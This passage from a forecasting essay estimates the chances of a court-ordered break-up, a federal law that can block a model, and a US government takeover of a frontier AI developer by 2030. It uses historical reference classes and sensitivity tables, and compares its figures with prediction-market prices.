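A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 17% to 30%. The Wilson method, which works better for modest samples, gives 17% to 31%.

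Both calculations assume that the 145 suits were independent, but most came in three waves. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average cluster size and ρ measures how alike the cases in a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than by chance) to 1 (identical).

If the 145 suits came in three waves of about 48 each and ρ were just 0.05, they would provide about as much information as 43 independent suits. The interval would then widen to between 13% and 38%. Nobody has measured ρ for these suits, so the direction of this correction is more reliable than its size.

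Even the wider interval covers only chance variation. It doesn't include uncertainty about how to define a "substantial" divestiture, a choice that alone moves the rate from 23% to 18%, or the larger uncertainty about whether an AI developer belongs in the same reference class as Standard Oil.

### How much the recent failures matter

None of the four attempts to break up a technology company since 1998 has succeeded so far. Simply adding these cases to the old ones gives a break-up rate of 34 of 149, or 22.8%. If the old suits count as only 43 independent cases, with ten break-ups among them, the new rate is 10 of 47, or about 21%. Either way, the four failures lower the rate by two percentage points or less.

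Someone who ignored the older suits would have only the recent record of none in four. Its 95% interval runs from 0% to 60%, so the record is less damning than it looks.

The more relevant starting point for a company that built its own AI models is Posner's figure of under 10% for suits over conduct. The published figure comes without a case count, so a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give it. If the forecaster treats 10% as two break-ups in 20 cases, adding four failures lowers the rate to 2 in 24, or 8%. If it is treated as one in ten, the rate falls to 7%, and if it is treated as ten in 100, the rate stays just under 10%. Starting from two in 20, it would take 20 straight failures to halve the rate.

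Three of the four cases are still on appeal, and the later judges relied on the earlier rulings. Both are reasons to give the four failures slightly less weight than four final, independent ones.

### A court-ordered break-up by the end of 2030

For this forecast, a frontier AI developer must have finished divesting a substantial part of its AI work by 31 December 2030, under a US court's order or a settlement the court approved. The probability is:

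P(suit filed in time) × P(break-up, if sued) × P(finished in time, if the suit leads to a break-up)

Each term is conditional on the earlier ones. The estimate for the last term, for example, should exclude suits that ended quickly because the firm accepted mild conditions.

We estimate a 25% chance that a suit is filed in time. The US government has filed six major monopolization suits against technology companies since May 1998, about one every five years. At that rate, we would expect 0.85 suits in the next four years. We assume that a third of such suits would concern a frontier developer's AI work, which gives 0.28 expected suits and a chance of at least one of 1 − e^(−0.28), or about 25%. Five of the six suits came within three and a half years of each other, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Close competition between developers is a reason to lower the estimate.

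**Break-up, if sued: 8%.** This is the updated figure for suits over conduct.

I assume a **5% chance that the break-up is finished in time**, which is probably generous. Among the seven famous suits, the quickest break-ups took five years from filing to completion. A suit filed tomorrow would have only four years, so it would meet the deadline only with an unusually fast settlement.

The product is 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%. The table varies one input at a time and keeps the other two at their central values.

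| Input | Low | Central | High | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suit filed in time | 10% | 25% | 50% | 0.04% to 0.2% |
| Break-up, if sued | 3% | 8% | 20% | 0.04% to 0.25% |
| Finished in time | 1% | 5% | 20% | 0.02% to 0.4% |

Time matters most. Setting all three inputs to their high values still gives only 2%. "Under 1%" is a more honest answer than exactly 0.1%, because the chance that the formula has missed some route to a break-up is probably larger than 0.1%.

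The deadline is easier to meet if a trial judge's order counts, even one that an appeal has put on hold. The trial court ruled against Standard Oil three years after the suit began, and the judge in the Microsoft case ordered the company broken up after two. Raising the last input to 25% on that basis gives a forecast of 0.5%.

Dropping the requirement that the break-up include AI work matters even more. The FTC is already trying to revive its case against Meta, which also develops AI. Assuming a 20% chance that the FTC revives the case, a 20% chance that the revived case leads to a break-up and a 20% chance that Meta then completes the sale by 2030, the probability of a completed sale by then is 0.8%. Most of the probability in a loosely worded forecast about breaking up "an AI company" would therefore come from the chance that Meta has to sell Instagram.

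### A federal law that can stop a model

The US government has already blocked a frontier model once. On 12 June 2026 it used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and complying meant disabling both models for every customer. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and considered the bypass minor.

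The government relented, and Anthropic planned to restore access on 1 July (Moon 2026, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*). The 19-day suspension formally constrained a developer's central product without requiring a lawsuit or a new law. It also showed that an export control can stop domestic sales as well as foreign ones.

The broad question of whether the government will block a model has therefore already resolved. The narrower question forecast here is whether, by 31 December 2030, a federal statute will be in force that lets a public body forbid the release of a frontier model or set conditions on it. Its probability is the chance that Congress passes an AI safety law in time, times the chance that the law contains such a power, times the chance that the power takes effect by the deadline.

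**The forecast uses a 50% chance that a law passes in time.** Six of the eleven crashes and scandals in the earlier comparison (55%) led to a national law within about four years. Adding ten forgotten scandals that had no consequences lowers the share to 29%. For railroads, about ten Congresses met before one passed the Interstate Commerce Act. If each of the next two Congresses had a 10% chance of passing a law, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9², or 19%.

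The central figure is near the top of this range because several bills are ready, members of both parties support some of them, and new AI incidents keep occurring. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, report that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

The assumed chance that an enacted law includes the **power to block a model** is **60%**. All three main proposals include this power, but a bill with industry support is more likely to pass and more likely to lack it.

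If a law were equally likely to pass at any point in the next four years and took a year to take effect, as the Banking Act did, it would have a 75% chance of being in effect by the deadline. An 18-month delay would lower that to about 63%, and a 19-year delay like the railroads' would lower it to zero.

The result is 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.75 = 22.5%, or about 23%.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Resulting forecast |
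|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law passed in time | 20% | 50% | 80% | 9% to 36% |
| Power to block a model | 30% | 60% | 90% | 11% to 34% |
| In effect by the deadline | 40% | 75% | 95% | 12% to 29% |

The chance of passage matters most, closely followed by the law's content. The forecast is 2% with all the inputs low and 68% with all of them high. The record rules out little besides near-certainty in either direction.

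The question's wording matters as much as any of the inputs. If the question also counted a lasting executive rule, and such a rule had a 30% chance of appearing by 2030 whether or not Congress acted, the probability would be 1 − 0.775 × 0.70, or 46%, twice the original figure.

### A public takeover

This event requires the US government to assume ownership or operation of a frontier AI developer by the end of 2030, even temporarily. The wartime cases suggest splitting the calculation in two:

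P(major war) × P(takeover, if war) + P(no major war) × P(takeover, if no war)

The estimated chance of a major war over four years is 10%. Since 1900 the United States has mobilized its economy for three wars, starting in 1917, 1941 and 1950. Three in 127 years is 2.4% a year, or about 9% over four years. With only three events, the 95% interval for the four-year chance runs from about 2% to 24%.

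**If there is a war, the estimated chance of a government takeover is 30%.** The government seized companies' property in all three wars. In the First World War it took over whole industries. In the Second it seized dozens of individual plants, many because of strikes. In the Korean War it seized steel mills but had to give them back. We can only guess whether it would take over an AI developer, since it could probably get what it needed through contracts and priority orders.

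The forecast also assumes a **2% chance of a takeover if there is no war**. The most likely route is a financial rescue, as in September 2008, when the US government took control of the failing mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) recommends something similar for AI. But a rescue need not become a takeover. The East India Company's loan of 1773 came with oversight but left the company in charge.

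The result is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 4.8%, or about 5%.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major war | 2% | 10% | 25% | 3% to 9% |
| Takeover, if war | 10% | 30% | 70% | 3% to 9% |
| Takeover, if no war | 0.5% | 2% | 10% | 3% to 12% |

The peacetime input has the smallest central value of the three, but it affects the forecast most because peace is much more likely than war. It is also the hardest to estimate from the historical record. The forecast ranges from under 1% with all the inputs low to 25% with all of them high.

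Partial public ownership is more likely than a takeover, but it is a different event. In June 2026, President Trump spoke favourably of a "partnership" between the public and AI companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Sam Altman reportedly suggested that leading AI companies each give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic had held no such talks with the White House by early July, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026). A 5% stake would not give the government ownership of a company or the power to run it.

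### The workshop on government-led AI

The most careful published forecast comes from a workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours. They made private estimates, read each other's reasoning, looked at data on past technologies, discussed their disagreements and estimated again.

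Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system that makes leading research teams ten times as fast at improving algorithms. They had to assume that someone in the United States would build it by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model.

The average answer was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and experts 40%. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideal, fully informed forecaster. On average, this range ran from 11% to 61%. The discussion changed few people's minds, since their first estimates closely predicted their last.

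The reference classes consisted of 35 American innovations in five groups, with these shares led by the government:

- Very large projects, 78%
- Ambitious science and engineering projects, 63%
- Technologies with both civilian and military uses, 57%
- General-purpose technologies, 40%
- Past AI systems, 23%

An online tool that weighted the five groups equally gave 59%, with an interval of 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but their estimates remained far below 59%. Some of them argued that the government now prefers to leave AI to private companies and may not act before the system arrives.

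An earlier dataset by Anderson-Samways, with some later adjustments, gives a similar result. It covers 27.5 innovations between 1886 and 2023 (the fraction comes from partial cases), and the US government had at least half of the control over 7.7 of them, or 28%. The share was 35% during wars and the Cold War and 19% in peacetime. It was 38% for projects that cost the equivalent of a billion dollars or more and 24% for the rest. The Wilson interval for the overall rate runs from 15% to 47%, so these subgroup differences could easily be due to chance.

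The coding also depends on which moment counts as the invention. The airplane is coded as private because the Wright brothers did not work for the government, but this ignores how closely aircraft makers later worked with the military. A forecaster who dated AI to its earliest neural networks would make the same mistake.

Both datasets record who built a technology, not how often governments take control of existing companies. One workshop participant gave a low estimate for nationalization partly because the data contained no examples of it, but a list of inventions would contain few if any. The telephone was a private invention, yet the government took over the telephone companies 42 years later.

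The workshop's narrower estimates, 4% for nationalization and 3% for legal compulsion, are closer to the events in the historical record. The nationalization estimate covers only a project that moves from a private laboratory to a government one while it is under way. If the government seized the company before the project began, the project would fall under government laboratories, which the workshop gave a separate 4%. If the government seized the finished system, the project would not count as government-led, although three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after someone else had built it.

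The 3% for compulsion is also narrow, because the workshop asked about forcing a company to build a new system. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein 2026) describes how, on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms or face the act. Hegseth wanted access to technology that Anthropic had already built. Rozenshtein thinks the law is ambiguous and that whether it applies depends on what exactly the government demands. In March, traders on Manifold's *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) gave a 13% chance that the government would use the act to compel Anthropic by July.

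### Soft nationalization

Some people who study AI policy expect the government to gain control of AI developers without ever owning them. They call this "soft nationalization". Their argument has three steps:

- As AI becomes more important to national security, the government will want more say over who builds it and who can use it.
- A full takeover would be expensive and disruptive. Google and Meta are worth more than a trillion dollars each, and their AI work is hard to separate from the rest of the business. A takeover would also end the competition that helped put American developers ahead.
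- The government can get most of what it wants by milder means, such as placing officials inside companies, approving large training runs, restricting customers or appointing directors. It will add these measures as concerns grow, and use total nationalization only as a last resort.

The East India Company is a good historical match, since Parliament added one control after another and took over the company's territories only after a revolt. The events of 2026 also fit, including the supply chain label and the 19-day suspension of Anthropic's models.

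But government control does not always grow. China's government eased its campaign against Alibaba within two years, and Congress returned the railroads to private control after the First World War. A government can also stop after its first step, or that step can serve the companies, as state electricity commissions may have done.

A forecast of soft nationalization is hard to test because almost any new rule could count as a step towards it. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* offers a definition that requires government powers in at least two of three categories, but a single listed measure is enough to satisfy a category. One such measure is a permanent government liaison inside the company with broad oversight authority. The evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside developers might qualify as such liaisons.

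In September 2025, traders gave a 78% chance that at least one frontier company would meet this definition by January 2030, and a 47% chance of total nationalization. Only nine people had traded. The 78% is mostly a forecast of regulation, so a forecaster should compare it with the statutory cases, not the wartime takeovers.

### Market prices for a takeover

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts, Kalshi is an exchange where people trade on future events with real money, and Manifold uses play money. Their estimates differ widely:

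- Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) stood at 20% in November 2025, with 82 forecasters. The deadline is the end of 2028, and control of a single AI project would count.
- Kalshi's contract pays out if the government takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030. The price was 37% on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026), and 40% later that spring, according to Octagon AI.
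- Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* was at 23% in September 2025, with nine traders. The government would have to assume ownership or control of a leading laboratory.
- Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027* was at 14% in April 2026, with four traders. A power to override the company's board on core decisions would count.
- In June 2026 another Manifold market put the chance that a top American laboratory would be nationalized by 2030 at 65%, with 39 forecasters, according to CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030*.
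- Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* gave a 12% chance in December 2024 that this group would belong to a nationalized organization. It had 69 forecasters and, unlike the others, no fixed date.

These prices are hard to reconcile. Nationalizing a top laboratory is one way of taking control of an AI company, so it can't be more likely than taking control by any means over the same period. Yet the Manifold price for the narrower event was 65%, and the Kalshi price for the broader one was 40%. The Manifold price dates from June 2026, when Anthropic's models were suspended, and traders may have been reacting to the suspension.

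Kalshi's price of 40% over less than four years implies a chance of about 13% a year, while the 5% forecast above implies about 1.2%. Part of this tenfold difference comes from the wording, because Kalshi's contract covers a small start-up or a single project as well as a frontier developer. The traders may also know something that a count of old wars leaves out, such as how willing the current administration is to pressure AI companies.

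The Kalshi market was also very thin. Octagon AI counted 419 contracts traded, worth about $170 in total at 40 cents each. The price fell nine points on one day in April and recovered two days later, for no apparent reason. A trader who thought the price was wrong would have had to wait until 2030 for a small profit.

### Market prices for regulation

Forecasts of regulation match the statutory cases more closely. In August 2025 Metaculus users gave a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would require safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029 (Metaculus, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29*, 2025). This is compatible with the 23% forecast above, since the event is easier to achieve (an executive order would count) but has a deadline two years earlier.

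Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* covers almost the same question as the forecast here. It requires a law that could keep a model off the market for failing an evaluation or licensing test. In December 2025, its probability of such a law before 2031 was 71%.

That price deserves little weight. Only four people had traded, and they gave a higher chance of a law before 2029 (69%) than before 2030 (66%), which is impossible. They also gave a 34% chance that a law would be in force before January 2026, then a few weeks away, and no such law appeared.

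In April 2026 Manifold listed an 82% chance of testing requirements for frontier models by 2028, but only a 25% chance that Congress would pass a federal AI law in 2026. The second forecast looks reasonable, since Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December.

### Testing the forecasts against the record

Whether the historical cases can inform a forecast depends on what its reference class consists of, which historical outcome matches the event it predicts, and whether that outcome has ever happened in the time the forecast allows. None of the markets came with its own reference class.

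| Forecast | Reference class | Closest outcome in the record | Has it happened that fast? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop: government-led project, 34% | Inventions | None for most of it | Not applicable | Out of reach |
| Workshop: nationalization or compulsion, 7% | Inventions | Public takeover | Yes, in wartime | Broadly supported |
| Dataset of 27.5 innovations, 28% | Inventions | None | Not applicable | Out of reach |
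| Metaculus: control of any company or project before 2029, 20% | None | Public takeover | Yes, in wartime | High, unless small projects count |
| Kalshi: the same before 2030, 37–40% | None | Public takeover | Yes, in wartime | Contradicted for a frontier developer |
| Manifold: major laboratory before 2029, 23% | None | Public takeover | Yes, in wartime | High |
| Manifold: top laboratory by 2030, 65% | None | Public takeover | Yes, in wartime | Contradicted |
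| Manifold: soft nationalization by 2030, 78% | None | Mostly regulation | Yes, after crises | Unclear, because the definition is so broad |
| Metaculus: safety checks before 2029, 35% | None | Regulation | Yes, after crises | Supported |
| Manifold: national law before 2031, 71% | None | Regulation | Yes, after crises | Contradicted, but only just |

A forecast is "contradicted" here if its figure is higher than the calculation gives even with every input at its high value. Such a forecast could still be right, because a major war, or a decision that AI is too important to leave to private companies, could make a takeover far more likely than old cases suggest. But someone who forecasts 65% should be able to say which of these they expect and how likely it is.

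The workshop's 7% and the 5% calculated above are probabilities of different events. The workshop assumed that a particular AI system arrives by 2035 and left out seizures after the system is finished, while the calculation covers any takeover by 2030. The closeness of the two figures therefore supports only the broad conclusion that the probability is small but not negligible.

### A checklist

A reader can judge most forecasts about controlling an AI developer with these questions:

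- What exactly has to happen, and would an event from 2026, such as the 19-day suspension, already count?
- Does the forecast concern a new law, a court order, a takeover or a voluntary partnership?
- Is the reference class made up of firms that governments tried to control, or of something else, such as inventions?
- Does it include the firms that governments left alone and the attempts that failed?
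- Is the probability conditional on something, such as a suit or the arrival of a particular AI system?
- Has any past case finished in the time allowed, counting appeals and the time needed to carry out the order?
- Which input is a guess, and how far does the answer move when that input changes?
- For a market price, how many people traded, when, and do the prices for related questions add up?
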